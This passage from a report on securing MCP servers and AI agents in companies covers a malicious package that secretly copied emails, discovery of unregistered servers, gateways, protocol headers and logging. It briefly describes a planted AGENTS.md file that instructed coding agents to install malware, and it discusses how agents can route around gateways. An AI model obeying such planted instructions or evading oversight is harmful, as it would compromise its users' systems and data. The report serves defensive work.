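The activity would have been hard to notice on the user's machine. The AI application started the same server as before, and the server contacted Postmark to send an email, as the user expected. The added line only put another recipient on the message, so Postmark's systems would deliver the extra copy, and the user's machine would not need to connect to the developer's domain.

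A log of tool calls would probably not have shown the hidden recipient either, because the server added it after receiving the call. If an agent asked the server to email an invoice to Ana, the tool call would list only Ana as the recipient, and the result would report that the email had been sent. The second address would appear only in the server's request to Postmark and the resulting mail records. An investigator could find the discrepancy by comparing the recipients in the tool call with those in the mail log.

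Koi says its software flagged the package because its behaviour had changed between versions. It also says no traditional security tool would have caught this, but Koi sells an alternative to those tools and reports no comparison with them. A simple search of outgoing mail for an unfamiliar address copied on every message could also have detected the package, though only after the first emails had leaked.

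Koi's estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day is best read as a rough guess. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that 20% were in active use, counted these as 300 organisations, and assumed 10 to 50 emails a day from each. But Paubox, an email security company, gives a total of 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared, so the weekly rate could not have lasted long. That total may also include harmless early versions and repeated downloads by the same users.

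Postmark said that it had nothing to do with the package and that its own service remained secure. Postmark and Koi told users to remove the package, check their email logs, and replace any passwords or keys they had sent by email during the affected period. Koi also recommended reviewing every other MCP server in use and finding out who had written it.

Such a review needs version numbers as much as package names. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software security problems, lists the package as malicious from version 1.0.16. OSV published the entry on 26 September, nine days after that version came out. A company that had recorded package versions could have searched its records for the affected ones immediately. A company that had recorded only names would have had to check each machine, because the server would have looked the same in its inventory before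 and after the change.

An attacker can also target the instructions that an agent trusts. *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports on a planted `AGENTS.md` file, a type of instruction file that coding agents read automatically. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that the file contained instructions to install a known malicious package, and that the security company that found the file stopped the agent before any code ran but could not determine how the file had arrived.

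### Telling an attack from well-meant use

A well-meaning employee who connects an unapproved AI tool can usually explain the connection when asked. In the attacks above, an outsider used the company's access for their own purposes. The two cases differ in who controls the access and what they intend, and logs record both only indirectly.

Company approval is a poor guide to whether a tool is part of an attack. Drift was an approved integration at companies that lost data through it. An employee might have installed `postmark-mcp` in good faith without asking anyone. In that case, the server was shadow AI from the start and became part of an attack when it was updated to version 1.0.16.

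Many signs of an attack can also have an innocent explanation. An employee might connect a home-made agent to Salesforce with their own account, run it from a rented cloud server using a common Python library, and have it start by listing the available data and counting the records. That activity could look much like the first few days of Cloudflare's timeline.

Knowing who owns the credential helps separate these cases. If the token belongs to an employee, the security team can ask that employee about the activity. Drift's token was meant for Drift's own servers, so a successful login from another address had no obvious legitimate purpose. Deleting an export job within half a minute of its completion and adding a hidden outside recipient to every email are also suspicious, although an employee could conceivably have set up either for a harmless reason.

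These differences affect what a defender should do first. The team can usually talk to the owner of an unapproved but apparently harmless workflow before switching it off, since other people may depend on it. If a supplier's token is used from an unfamiliar address, it is safer to revoke the token before investigating. The team should remove a server like `postmark-mcp` immediately, then ask the employee who installed it when they did so and which emails they sent through it. Employees are more likely to answer fully if the company treats them as victims.

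## Finding servers and workflows that nobody registered

A security team can't question the owner of an unapproved server or remove a malicious one unless it knows the server exists. Nobody appears to have counted unregistered MCP servers across a representative group of companies. The published figures cover installed servers, public listings or AI tools in general, and most come from firms that sell products for finding or managing such servers and tools.

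### What the published figures count

The earlier finding that 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server comes from Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026). Snyk sells discovery tools, and developers whose machines send it data may not be typical. Some of the servers counted may also be fully approved. Snyk warns that servers may be missing from a company's central inventory, but it doesn't say how many were missing.

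Snyk's *Inside the Agentic Development Supply Chain* (2026) adds that these developers had 4,524 different server configurations, nearly one for each of the about 5,000 developers who had a server. Some configurations may be the same server with different settings, but a list of popular servers would probably still miss many.

Canale and Soulis also cite Snyk for the claim that security teams see about a third of their organisation's AI. Snyk's *Enterprises Are Blind to Two-Thirds of Their Own AI Attack Surface* (2026) bases this on scans of 1.39 million code repositories from more than 3,000 customer accounts. The scans found about three times as many AI components as a list of models alone would show. The claim therefore seems to depend on security teams listing only models, and it is weak evidence about unregistered MCP servers.

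OX Security, another vendor, analyzed 15,465 servers listed in the public registries where people find them. *Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, 2026), by OX's Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, reports that the servers shared 5,095 hostnames. About 15.6% of the hostnames led to machines outside the United States, including 19 in China and 18 in Russia. Another 2.3% led to no machine, and six of these used expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. Whoever registered one would receive requests from any agent that still had the old address.

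Bustan says the servers came from five registries, while Muncaster (2026), in *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*, names three. Either way, OX measured which servers people could install, and its results don't show how many companies use them or whether those companies approved them.

Internet scans count servers that outsiders can reach. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) reported 12,520 MCP services on 28 April and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Censys, which sells scanning data, had started looking for them only on 24 April, so much of the increase may come from better coverage. *Exposed by Design* (2026) used eleven public sources and reports about 640 confirmed active servers in July, which it treats as a lower bound. Neither count measures shadow AI, because many reachable servers are meant to be public.

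*Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a much higher figure from Reco, which sells security software for AI. Using data from large enterprises, Reco found that 80% of AI tools had no IT oversight. It also estimated that smaller companies have 414 unapproved tools per 1,000 employees. These figures cover AI tools of all kinds.

Stacklok's *Shadow MCP* makes the most relevant comparison, but for only one unnamed company. An engineering leader at the company thought it ran four or five MCP servers, but a discovery script found about 30. Stacklok sells a registry for MCP servers, so it had an obvious reason to choose a striking example. A better study would run the same search at many companies and report the share of servers missing from each company's inventory.

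### A model of how unapproved tools accumulate

Canale and Soulis offer a simple model of how the number of unapproved tools could grow. It counts *artifacts*, meaning the scripts, automations, MCP servers and similar things that employees and their agents create without approval:

X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ)·X(t) + ρ·A(t)

- X(t) is the number of unapproved artifacts in month t.
- A(t) is the number of employees who use an unapproved agent in that month.
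- ρ is the number of artifacts that each of these employees creates per month.
- δ is the share of artifacts that disappear each month, because the company retires them or people abandon them.
- φ is the share of artifacts that are themselves agentic, such as an automation that calls a model.
- σ is the number of new artifacts that each agentic artifact creates per month without a person's involvement.

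Suppose a company has 100 artifacts. During a month, 100·δ of them disappear and the existing ones create 100·σφ more. If employees create none, the total is still multiplied by 1 − δ + σφ every month, so it grows exponentially when σφ is greater than δ.

If σφ is smaller than δ, the total levels off. Canale and Soulis give an example with ρ = 0.5, δ = 0.15 and σφ = 0.10. Once everyone uses an agent, the number of artifacts per employee settles where gains equal losses:

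0.5 / (0.15 − 0.10) = 10

At that level, 1.5 of each employee's 10 artifacts disappear each month. The existing artifacts automatically generate 1.0 new ones, and the employee creates the other 0.5.

The table shows how much depends on δ and σφ, with ρ fixed at 0.5. For simplicity, it assumes that no artifacts exist at the start and that everyone uses an agent from the first month.

| δ | σφ | Artifacts per employee after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Long run |
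|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | Settles at 3.3 |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 4.6 | 7.1 | 8.4 | Settles at 10 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 6.0 | 12.0 | 18.0 | Grows by 0.5 a month |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 8.0 | 22.3 | 47.9 | Growth approaches 5% a month |

All of these values are illustrative. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ, and they don't claim that any company has crossed the threshold. Near the threshold, a small change in σφ has a large effect on the result. If σφ were 0.14 instead of 0.10 in their example, the total would settle at 50 artifacts per employee instead of 10. The model therefore can't predict how many tools a real company will have. Canale and Soulis also acknowledge that it leaves out limits such as computing budgets and the number of useful tasks.

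A company could start to measure σ for one product, n8n, which logs calls to its MCP server, including those that create workflows. The company could check how many of the calling agents were themselves running unattended.

The model also treats an abandoned artifact as gone. This is reasonable for a script nobody runs any more, but an abandoned MCP server may stay online with working credentials.

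### Matching traffic to a catalogue

Cloud application discovery depends on a catalogue of known services. The catalogue in Microsoft's Defender for Cloud Apps lists more than 31,000 applications and now has a category for MCP servers. It covers only public cloud applications, and Microsoft says the product can't discover applications outside it by default. According to Microsoft, a company can add an internal application by hand, but someone has to know about the application first.

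Netskope's *MCP Catalog* lists only 13 public servers, while OX found 5,095 hostnames in public registries. Netskope's list may have grown since, but no catalogue is likely to include a server that an employee wrote last week.

Even a complete catalogue would miss servers that run locally and workflows that run in a vendor's cloud. Reco analysed 500 MCP servers, and only a little over a quarter had a network endpoint.

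A newer method recognises the protocol itself, so it doesn't need a catalogue. *Going Deeper* (Trent, 2026) describes a preview feature in Microsoft's Global Secure Access that logs remote MCP traffic, including traffic to private servers. The feature generally requires client software on the device and TLS inspection, and it misses stdio servers.

### Listing OAuth grants

When Maria connects Zapier to the company's mail system, the mail system stores a *grant*, a record of the permissions she gave Zapier. An administrator can usually list these grants, look for AI products and automation platforms, and ask the people who approved them what they are for. This works even if Maria set up the connection on her home computer, because the mail system keeps the record.

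The list shows what a tool may do, such as read all mail, so a team can use it to decide which grants to investigate first. The list doesn't show which workflows use the grant. Maria could have one Zapier workflow or fifty, and adding an AI step to one of them wouldn't change the grant.

Suppliers can also add agents to products that already have access. Reco's chief executive, Ofer Klein, warns that such agents can act through existing permissions and grants, so a company that reviews only new grants would miss them.

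API keys and many service accounts don't produce OAuth grants, so the team has to list them separately. A local server that only reads files on a laptop may need no credential. The team also has to check every important application, because a grant in the customer database may not appear in the company's central login system. Some grants will belong to tools that people no longer use, but these are still worth revoking.

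### Reading workflow definitions

A workflow product stores each workflow as a definition that lists its steps and how they connect. A company with administrator access can export these definitions and search them for AI nodes. The search would reveal Maria's change in March, which none of the application logs showed.

The search should cover several kinds of step:

- AI nodes, and any tools in their settings.
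- Steps that call an MCP server or make the workflow available as one.
- General web-request steps that contact a model provider.
- Code steps, which may call a model without naming it in any standard field.

Code steps and web requests are the hardest to search, because the model service's address may come from a variable or an earlier step, or belong to an unfamiliar relay. Comparing each week's export with the previous one would show which workflows changed, so a reviewer wouldn't have to reread them all.

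The team can export workflow definitions only from accounts it administers. If Maria had built the workflow in a personal Zapier account, the company would have no definition to read, though its applications might still list the access she granted to Zapier. To find out whether an AI step ever ran, the team also needs the run history.

### Querying cloud resources for untagged servers

Developers also run MCP servers in the company's own cloud accounts. Cloud platforms let them attach *tags* (short labels) to each resource. *MCP09*, Microsoft's guidance for Azure, recommends mandatory tags for approval, owner and security review date on all computing resources. A policy can block the creation of any resource that lacks them.

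The policy works at the moment of deployment, so a company also has to search for resources that already exist. In Azure, a query like this one lists container applications without the approval tag:

```
resources
| where type =~ 'microsoft.app/containerapps'
| where isempty(tostring(tags['mcp-server-approved']))
| project name, resourceGroup, location
```

The results would include ordinary websites as well as MCP servers, because a resource's type doesn't show which protocol its program uses. To pick out the MCP servers, somebody has to filter the list by name, contact the owners or test the addresses. Microsoft also sells Defender for Cloud, which it says can find MCP servers that a company hosts across several cloud providers.

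Microsoft illustrates the risk with a data science team that sets up a server for a conference demonstration. The server is open to the internet, has no authentication on its tools and uses `conference123` as its administrator password. The team forgets about it, and three months later an outside researcher finds the server and the credentials for internal databases stored on it. The server's missing owner tag could have drawn attention to it much earlier.

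Tags can be misleading because a developer can copy `mcp-server-approved=true` from another project, or add an MCP server to a container that already has the tag. The query also can't find a server in a personal cloud account or on a laptop. A company can also search for servers open to the internet by looking up its own domains and addresses in public sources like those *Exposed by Design* used, such as scan databases and records of web certificates.

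### Combining the lists

These methods may produce lists that seem to contradict each other. A reader of Trent's blog found 122 MCP connections on one Microsoft administration page and five MCP servers on another. Trent explains that the longer list showed connectors available to Microsoft's Copilot, whether or not anyone used them, and that some were on by default. The shorter list showed servers that Defender had detected. Both numbers could be correct, but neither list included every server in the company.

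Trent recommends merging the lists and removing duplicates. A web address can identify a remote server, and a command and package name or path can identify a local one. Each entry should also include the owner, the users and devices, the authentication method, the available tools and whether the company has approved the server. It should include the package version too, which mattered in the case of `postmark-mcp`.

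Local servers have to be found by scanning laptops. Workflows are better identified by the product's workflow ID than by an address, because thousands of customers may share the vendor's domain.

### Registries and allowlists

"Shadow MCP Servers" is ninth on a beta list of ten MCP risks from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance. OWASP defines them as unapproved or unsupervised deployments outside the organisation's formal security governance, which can include a server that the company approved and then neglected. Developers and data scientists often create shadow servers for experiments, with default passwords or overly broad permissions.

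A company *registry* lists known servers with their owners, versions and approval status. An *allowlist* is a rule that permits only approved servers. A registry is useful even without an allowlist, because developers can find an existing server instead of building another, and investigators can find out whom to contact.

A listing in a public registry is weak evidence that a server is safe. OX Security submitted a malicious test server to 11 public marketplaces, and nine accepted it without review.

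Microsoft describes a stricter process for its own staff. A server's owner declares its tools, the data it accesses, how callers authenticate and where it runs. Reviewers check the declaration, test the server and save a copy of its tool descriptions. If the descriptions later change, the server goes back for review. Microsoft says the number of shadow servers has fallen under this programme, but it gives no figures.

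A check of tool descriptions would probably not have caught `postmark-mcp`, since the added line could copy every email without changing the email tool's description. Pinning the approved version would have prevented the harmful update from installing automatically. Pinning is harder with a remote server, because its operator can replace the code without changing the address. Allowlisting a web address therefore means trusting whoever controls it, including someone who buys the domain after it expires.

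### Whether to block unregistered servers

Blocking is most justified where one mistake can do a lot of damage. Half of the 500 MCP servers that Reco analysed could run shell commands, and more than eight in ten could read or write local files. If such a server is malicious, a notice to the user may come too late. Blocking also makes the registry more complete, because people have to register a server before they can use it.

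Microsoft wants to go in this direction. Its staff receive a prompt to register when they connect to an unapproved server. The company is working towards a system that creates a draft registry entry, notifies the likely owner and blocks direct calls until the server passes review. (A gateway can enforce such a rule for remote servers.)

Canale and Soulis object that blocking pushes people towards personal devices, and the same objection applies to workflow products. An employee who can't add a server on a work laptop might build the same automation in a personal account with a vendor, and the company would lose the process records and configuration files that could have revealed it. Canale and Soulis also cite a model by Bello and Hastings in which prohibiting employees' own AI tools leaves the risk nearly unchanged. This is only modest support for the argument, because the result comes from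 a model and not from observing companies before and after a ban.

Canale and Soulis object mainly to companies that block tools before finding out what staff use or offering an alternative. They do not reject all restrictions. In their model, allowlists reduce ρ and σ, the rates at which people and agents create new artifacts.

The speed of approval probably matters a great deal. Stacklok argues that developers will use a server they found on GitHub if finding an approved one takes three days and a support ticket. This argument benefits Stacklok financially, but it fits older research on why employees adopt unapproved software.

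A sensible policy could depend on what the server can reach. If developers can add a tag and get a review quickly, a rule that blocks the creation of untagged cloud servers would barely slow them down, and it could have prevented the forgotten demonstration. For a local server that only reads project files, a notice and a deadline for registration may be enough. The company should block servers that can send data outside it or change customer records until someone has reviewed them.

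It is difficult to measure whether a block works. If the number of unregistered servers falls, employees may have stopped using them or moved them to personal devices, and the company's logs may look the same either way. An anonymous staff survey before and after the block could help distinguish the two.

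## Gateways and labelled requests

A registry lists the MCP servers a company has approved, but it doesn't control or record the calls that agents make to them. When agents send their MCP requests through an *MCP gateway* instead of directly to the servers, the gateway authorises and records each request before forwarding it.

Products sold as gateways do different jobs. *GatewayBench* (2026) compares seven gateways, including LiteLLM, Agentgateway and Amazon's AgentCore, that combine the tools of many servers into one catalogue for the model. It leaves out products that mainly manage infrastructure, such as Microsoft MCP Gateway, or translate between protocols. A company should therefore check that a product can enforce rules for individual tools before relying on it to do so.

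### How a gateway handles one request

Kumar, Wang and Manoharan (2026), in *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication*, describe a gateway that runs in front of dozens of MCP servers and serves an entire workforce. If Maria's AI assistant looked up a customer through such a gateway, the request would go roughly like this:

1. The gateway checks who is calling. Maria has logged in through the company's single sign-on, and her assistant presents a session handle that the gateway matches to her login. An unattended job would present the credential of a service account instead.
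2. It reads the method, `tools/call`, and the name of the tool, `find_customer`.
3. It checks whether Maria may use this tool. If the customer database accepts only a shared service account, the gateway also checks that she may act through that account.
4. It attaches the credential for the next system, which Maria's assistant never receives, and forwards the request.
5. It records the call, with both Maria's identity and the service account's, and passes back the result.

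In Kumar and colleagues' design, the database, not the gateway, decides which customer records Maria may read, using its existing permissions. This works well when the call runs under Maria's account. But a shared account may be able to read far more than she should, so the extra check in step 3 is very important.

The gateway can require an agent acting on someone's behalf to present a token that names both the person and the agent. This helps with unmarked AI decisions because the gateway's log shows whose agent made a call, even if the database's log shows only a service account. Kumar and colleagues report that when security reviewers asked what every agent had done for every user in the past month, one query of the gateway's log gave the answer. Previously, someone would have had to match incompatible logs from a dozen systems.

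### What it adds to a web proxy

A web proxy with TLS inspection could also read the tool's name. But the proxy passes on whatever credential the client already has, while a gateway can supply the credential itself and can therefore withhold it. Agents connect to the gateway as if it were the MCP server, so it can read their requests without intercepting a connection meant for another machine.

A gateway can also change which tools it offers the model. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) describes a proxy that labels each tool with attributes such as "payments" or "developer" and removes the tools that an agent's role doesn't permit, so the model never receives their descriptions. The proxy added negligible delay compared with the 0.5 to 30 seconds a model typically takes to answer, though the test ran on a single machine. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*,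 recommends that gateways also check for changed tool definitions.

Some gateways save space in the model's input by offering only a few general tools for searching the tool catalogue. If the model also runs other tools through a general tool, the agent's request may name only the general tool, so the gateway should record the specific tool it calls on the server.

### The same call before and after July 2026

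Until July 2026, a gateway had to read the body of each MCP message to learn which tool an agent was calling. In its May announcement of the release candidate, Model Context Protocol (2026) showed how the revision changes this. The two requests below show the same change for the customer lookup, omitting the login credential and some routine headers.

In the version of November 2025, the client first sent an `initialize` request. The server could reply with a session ID, which the client then had to repeat in each call:

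```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2025-11-25
Mcp-Session-Id: 52c7-a90e-41bf
Content-Type: application/json

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "find_customer",
            "arguments": {"email": "ana@example.com"}}}
```

In the version of 28 July 2026, there is no opening exchange and no session ID:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Method: tools/call
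Mcp-Name: find_customer
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Content-Type: application/json

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "find_customer",
            "arguments": {"email": "ana@example.com"},
            "_meta": {
              "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
              "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
              "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
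                {"name": "sales-assistant", "version": "1.2"}}}}
```

Every request must have an `Mcp-Method` header, which copies the method from the body. `Mcp-Name` copies the name of the tool or prompt, or the address of the resource that the client wants to read. A server can also mark individual tool inputs to be copied into headers. For example, if it marked a database's region, the region would be copied into the `Mcp-Param-Region` header.

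Körbächer (2026), in *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28*, gives the example of a security team that wants to allow each customer organisation at most ten `execute_sql` calls a minute, and none in a certain region from test machines. Before the new headers, the gateway had to search every message body for the tool's name and the region, and in most cases Körbächer has seen, nobody wrote such rules. Now ordinary web infrastructure can use the headers to apply the rule.

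Every system that handles the request can log the copied values. The Model Context Protocol proposal for the headers therefore advises server developers not to mark passwords, access keys or personal data for copying, so an email address like Ana's should stay in the request body.

### Why the headers and body must agree

Suppose a request has `find_customer` in its header and `delete_customer` in its body. A gateway that reads only the header would allow it as a lookup, and a server that reads only the body would then delete the customer. The specification prevents this by requiring servers that process the body to compare the two and reject the request if they differ. The server returns HTTP error 400 and an MCP error called `HeaderMismatch`. It must do the same if a required header is missing.

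A gateway can safely refuse a request because of its header, since a correct server would reject the request anyway if the header didn't match the body. Allowing a request because of its header is riskier, because the gateway then relies on the server to compare the two. Tigera's *The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways* recommends that gateways keep reading the body before allowing sensitive operations. Tigera sells a gateway that does this kind of check, but the advice is sound because a faulty or malicious server might skip the comparison.

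Servers that follow older versions of MCP are not required to compare a request's headers with its body. Model Context Protocol recommends that a gateway with header-based rules check the version header first and reject requests that use versions from before the revision. Körbächer suggests sending those requests to a slower path that inspects the body instead. This seems better for most companies at present, because so many servers still use the older versions.

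### Gateways without session IDs

A gateway built for the older protocol could use the session ID to send all of a client's requests to the same copy of a server, remember the client's name from the opening exchange, and group related calls in its log. Servers that support only the new version ignore the old session header and don't issue session IDs.

The gateway can get most of this information from each request instead. The credential identifies the caller, the body contains the client's self-reported name, and trace context can link the calls in one task. A login handle like Maria's can still work after the change if her assistant sends it as a credential. A gateway that stored logins under `Mcp-Session-Id` would need to be redesigned.

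Checking the credential on every request takes time, so a gateway may reuse the result of an earlier check. Körbächer points out that if it reuses a result for 60 seconds, a revoked token can keep working for up to 60 seconds.

Applications that need to remember something between calls can use an explicit *handle*. For example, one tool might create a shopping basket and return a `basket_id`, which the model includes in later calls. The tool's arguments then show which calls are connected. But a prompt injection might get the model to reveal or reuse the handle, so the server should check on every call that the handle belongs to the caller.

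Request counts can also be misleading. If a server needs confirmation from the user, it returns a question, and the client resends the original call with the answer and a new request ID. A client also has to send a new request if the connection breaks before the result arrives. In both cases, a gateway could record two tool calls for one intended action.

### What the headers leave out

Only systems that decrypt the traffic can read the headers. Körbächer says a gateway can read them before it reads any of the body, which is true once the gateway has decrypted the request.

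A tool's name also doesn't show what the tool does. The server's developer chooses the name, and two servers might each have a tool called `search`, one for public web pages and the other for salary records. The name can also stay the same when the server's code changes, as it could have with `postmark-mcp`. Even on a server that isn't malicious, `execute_sql` might read one row or delete a whole table, depending on its arguments.

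Tigera also points out that the new headers don't identify the caller, determine whether the call is allowed or create a record of it, so the gateway still needs a credential, a policy and a log.

### How far the revision has spread

The official development kits for TypeScript, Python, Go and C# supported the revision on the day of release, according to Model Context Protocol. Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP* describes announcements of support from cloud platforms and tool vendors within days. This evidence shows that developers could adopt the revision, but not how many did.

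Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, measured this directly. They drew 1,000 remote servers at random from the official MCP registry and sent each one a new-style request and an old-style one, without logging in. They did this on 24 October and again on 24 November:

| Response | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| Old version only | 499 | 400 |
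| Both versions | 98 | 123 |
| New version only | 29 | 26 |
| Login required | 292 | 275 |
| Unreachable or unclear | 82 | 176 |

Among the servers whose version the researchers could determine, the share that supported only the old version fell from 79.7% in October to 72.9% in November. The share fell partly because some servers stopped responding. One host accounted for 47 failures in November, and 46 of its servers had supported only the old version in October. Without that host, the October share would have been 78.1%.

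Following the same servers over time gives a better idea of how quickly they are adopting the new version. Of 422 servers that at first appeared to support only the old version and were still readable a month later, 27 appeared to have added the new one, 16 of them under a single domain. Some of the 27 may have supported the new version all along, because 17 had answered the new-style request in October by asking for a login. Excluding all servers that responded this way, Wang and colleagues found that 10 of the remaining 386 had added the new version in a month, or 2.6%.

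If that rate continued, about 53% of the old-version servers would still be unchanged after two years. At the higher rate of 27 in 422, about 20% would be. One month of data is a weak basis for a forecast, but at either rate gateways would have to handle old-style traffic for some time.

An earlier study that Wang and colleagues cite found the new version on 3 of 188 servers about four weeks after its release. The two studies used different samples and definitions, so the difference between their results doesn't measure growth. The shares above also exclude servers that require a login, which may include many that companies use for confidential data.

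Less is known about clients. Tiwari, who runs a testing service for MCP servers, reports in *Migrate to the MCP 2026-07-28 Spec* (2026) that plenty of clients still use development kits from 2025, but gives no figures. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) described support in Claude products as still rolling out on the day of release. Because an old client doesn't send the new headers even to a server that accepts both versions, a company can't rely on the headers until it has updated its clients too.

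Company equipment can also get in the way. Tiwari warns that new-style calls fail if a proxy strips headers it doesn't recognise.

### A label in the opening handshake

Sohail proposes a label that a network sensor could read without decryption. When a program opens an encrypted connection, it lists the application protocols it can use, such as `h2` for HTTP/2, in a part of the handshake called ALPN (Application-Layer Protocol Negotiation). Sohail suggests adding a value such as `mcp/1.0` or `agent/rpc` to this list.

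| | July 2026 headers | Proposed ALPN label |
|---|---|---|
| Readable without decryption | No | Usually |
| What it shows | The method and the tool | That the client offers to use MCP |
| Check on accuracy | Server compares headers with body | None proposed |
| Status in 2026 | Part of MCP since July | Proposal in an October workshop paper |

A company could use the label to find agent traffic and decrypt only that, instead of inspecting all staff browsing. The label would also help where one domain carries both MCP and ordinary web traffic.

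An ALPN label for MCP would work only for clients that choose to send it, so a home-made agent might well lack it. ALPN selects the protocol for a whole connection, and MCP runs on top of HTTP, so a standard would have to define which version of HTTP the label implies. Clients would probably also need to offer ordinary HTTP for servers that don't recognise the label. Anyone else on the network path could read it, including an internet provider or an attacker looking for agents.

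*Encrypted Client Hello* (ECH), an extension of TLS, would hide the label. The client sends an outer opening message that anyone can read, which usually names only the hosting company. This message contains an encrypted one with the real domain and list of protocols. The client encrypts the inner message with a key that the server's operator publishes in the domain name system. A sensor would read only the protocol list in the outer message, which need not mention MCP.

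ECH requires support from both the client and the server's operator, and a company can turn it off in much of the software it manages. The company has less control over scripts that include their own encryption library. If it uses TLS inspection instead, it can read the July headers and has little need for the label.

### Inspection rules for MCP messages

Sohail also proposes extending existing sensors to parse MCP. Suricata can run small scripts, and Zeek can load analysers for new protocols. Such additions could look for unusual tool arguments, too many remote commands, or content that suggests data theft. They would need decrypted traffic, and Sohail did not test any of them.

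Sohail wanted the sensors to follow the sequence of messages in a session, but the July revision removes the opening exchange and the session ID. A parser for the new version can interpret each request separately, but it needs another way to group requests, such as by credential. For now, a parser would have to handle both versions.

The July headers make simpler rules possible. This illustrative Suricata rule would raise an alert whenever decrypted traffic contains a call to a tool named `delete_customer`:

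```
alert http any any -> any any (msg:"MCP call to delete_customer";
  flow:to_server; http.header; content:"Mcp-Name: delete_customer";
  nocase; sid:1000001; rev:1;)
```

The rule shows that someone called the tool, and an analyst still has to find out whether the call was legitimate. Tool names with characters outside plain English text arrive encoded, so a rule for one of those tools would have to decode the name first.

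Many firewalls can already do something similar. According to the Model Context Protocol's header proposal, web application firewalls from Cloudflare, Amazon, Microsoft and others can act on headers, as can all major load balancers and nine of eleven popular rate-limiting products. These products can match any header, which suggests they can apply simple MCP rules but doesn't show that they understand the protocol.

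### Traffic that does not pass through the gateway

The main objection to gateways is that agents can do a lot without them. An agent can use local stdio servers, or skip MCP and call an application's programming interface directly. In *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison recalls that MCP lost some of its appeal once it became clear that an agent with a command line and `curl`, a common program for web requests, could do most of the same things. Maria's workflow in Zapier doesn't use MCP either, so it would leave no gateway record.

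**Endpoint controls.** A company can scan laptops for local servers and restrict which ones an AI application may start. *Governed MCP* (2026) goes further and puts a gateway inside the operating system's kernel. Agents run in a sandbox and can reach the machine's services only through this gateway, which checks each call against a policy and records the decision. Its basic permission check takes about 1.15 microseconds. The design is for agents compiled to WebAssembly, a portable program format, so it wouldn't cover an ordinary desktop application that starts a server with `npx`.

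**Outbound network restrictions.** A firewall can block laptops from connecting to known MCP servers and allow only the gateway to connect. A proxy that decrypts traffic could also look for `Mcp-Method` headers on requests sent straight to outside servers, which would reveal agents that bypass the gateway. Direct API calls are harder to block, because approved software may need the same domain. These restrictions also don't apply to workflows that run in a vendor's cloud.

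**Issuing credentials only through the gateway** is the strongest of the replies, because an agent without a valid credential can't read protected data, no matter where it runs. In Kumar and colleagues' design, the gateway holds the access keys to other systems, so an agent can't copy them into a script. *Mandato* (2026) describes a similar safeguard, in which MCP servers accept connections only from a proxy's cryptographic identity. An application that restricts an integration to the gateway's network address, as Okta did for Drift, would have some of the same protection.

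This works only if staff can't easily get another credential. If Maria can create an API key in the customer database, or approve an OAuth connection herself, she can give an agent access without the gateway. The company has to limit who can create keys or approve connections in each important application. It also has to protect the gateway especially well, because it would hold the credentials for dozens of servers and be as attractive to an attacker as Drift's store of tokens was.

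Kumar and colleagues found that the hardest part was getting every server team to use the gateway instead of building its own login system. They made the gateway convenient for employees by distributing one shared connector to all the servers behind it, so that nobody had to set up each server separately. Anthropic offers a similar arrangement for Claude, in which an administrator authorises a connector once and staff receive it when they first log in. Neither Kumar and colleagues nor Anthropic reports how many employees still connect agents in other ways.

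## Recording tool calls so that they can be traced

After an incident, an investigator has to find out who made the request, which agent acted on it, which tool the agent called and with what arguments, and what the tool returned. A gateway's log records much of this for the calls that pass through it, but not the conversation before the call or what the server did afterwards.

Many companies would have less information than that. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, found that many MCP implementations keep no logs or record only minimal operational data. Bishop Fox, a security company, cites a survey in which 82% of executives were confident that their policies protected against unauthorised agent actions, while only 21% had complete visibility of agents' permissions, tool use or data access. The other 79% may still have useful logs, since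 complete visibility is a demanding standard.

### What each log holds

- The host's log can hold the person's prompt, the model's choice of tool, the arguments and the result. It doesn't show what the server did to produce that result.
- The gateway's log holds the caller's verified identity and the decision to allow or refuse the call, but usually not the prompt.
- The MCP server's log can show which queries the server made. If every request reaches it through the gateway under one service account, it may not name the person.
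- The application's audit log names the account and the record, but normally has no field for a tool, an agent or a model.

Calls to local stdio servers and direct calls from workflows bypass the gateway, so they leave fewer records. Even with all four logs, matching entries by time fails when one service account makes dozens of reads a second for different people.

### MCP's logging feature is for debugging

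MCP's logging feature lets a server send diagnostic messages to the client, each with a severity from `debug` to `emergency`. In an example in Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026), a server reports that it could not connect to its database.

These messages make a poor audit trail. Under the July 2026 revision, a server may send them only for a request in which the client asks for them, and even then it doesn't have to. The specification forbids credentials and personal information in them, so a message should not name the user or the customer. They also go to the client, which can discard them and may be the program under investigation.

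The same revision deprecated the feature. It still works, and Model Context Protocol (2026) gives the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027 as the earliest that could remove it. Documentation for the official Python development kit, also from Model Context Protocol, notes that nothing inside the protocol replaces it. The project instead recommends two outside methods:

- **Standard error for local servers.** This is a separate output stream for diagnostics, since a stdio server's standard output carries the MCP messages. The host starts the server and can capture the stream, but the company still has to save the text and collect it from each laptop.
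- **OpenTelemetry for structured records.** This open-source project gives programs a common format for reporting what they do, and many companies already use it to find slow or failing requests.

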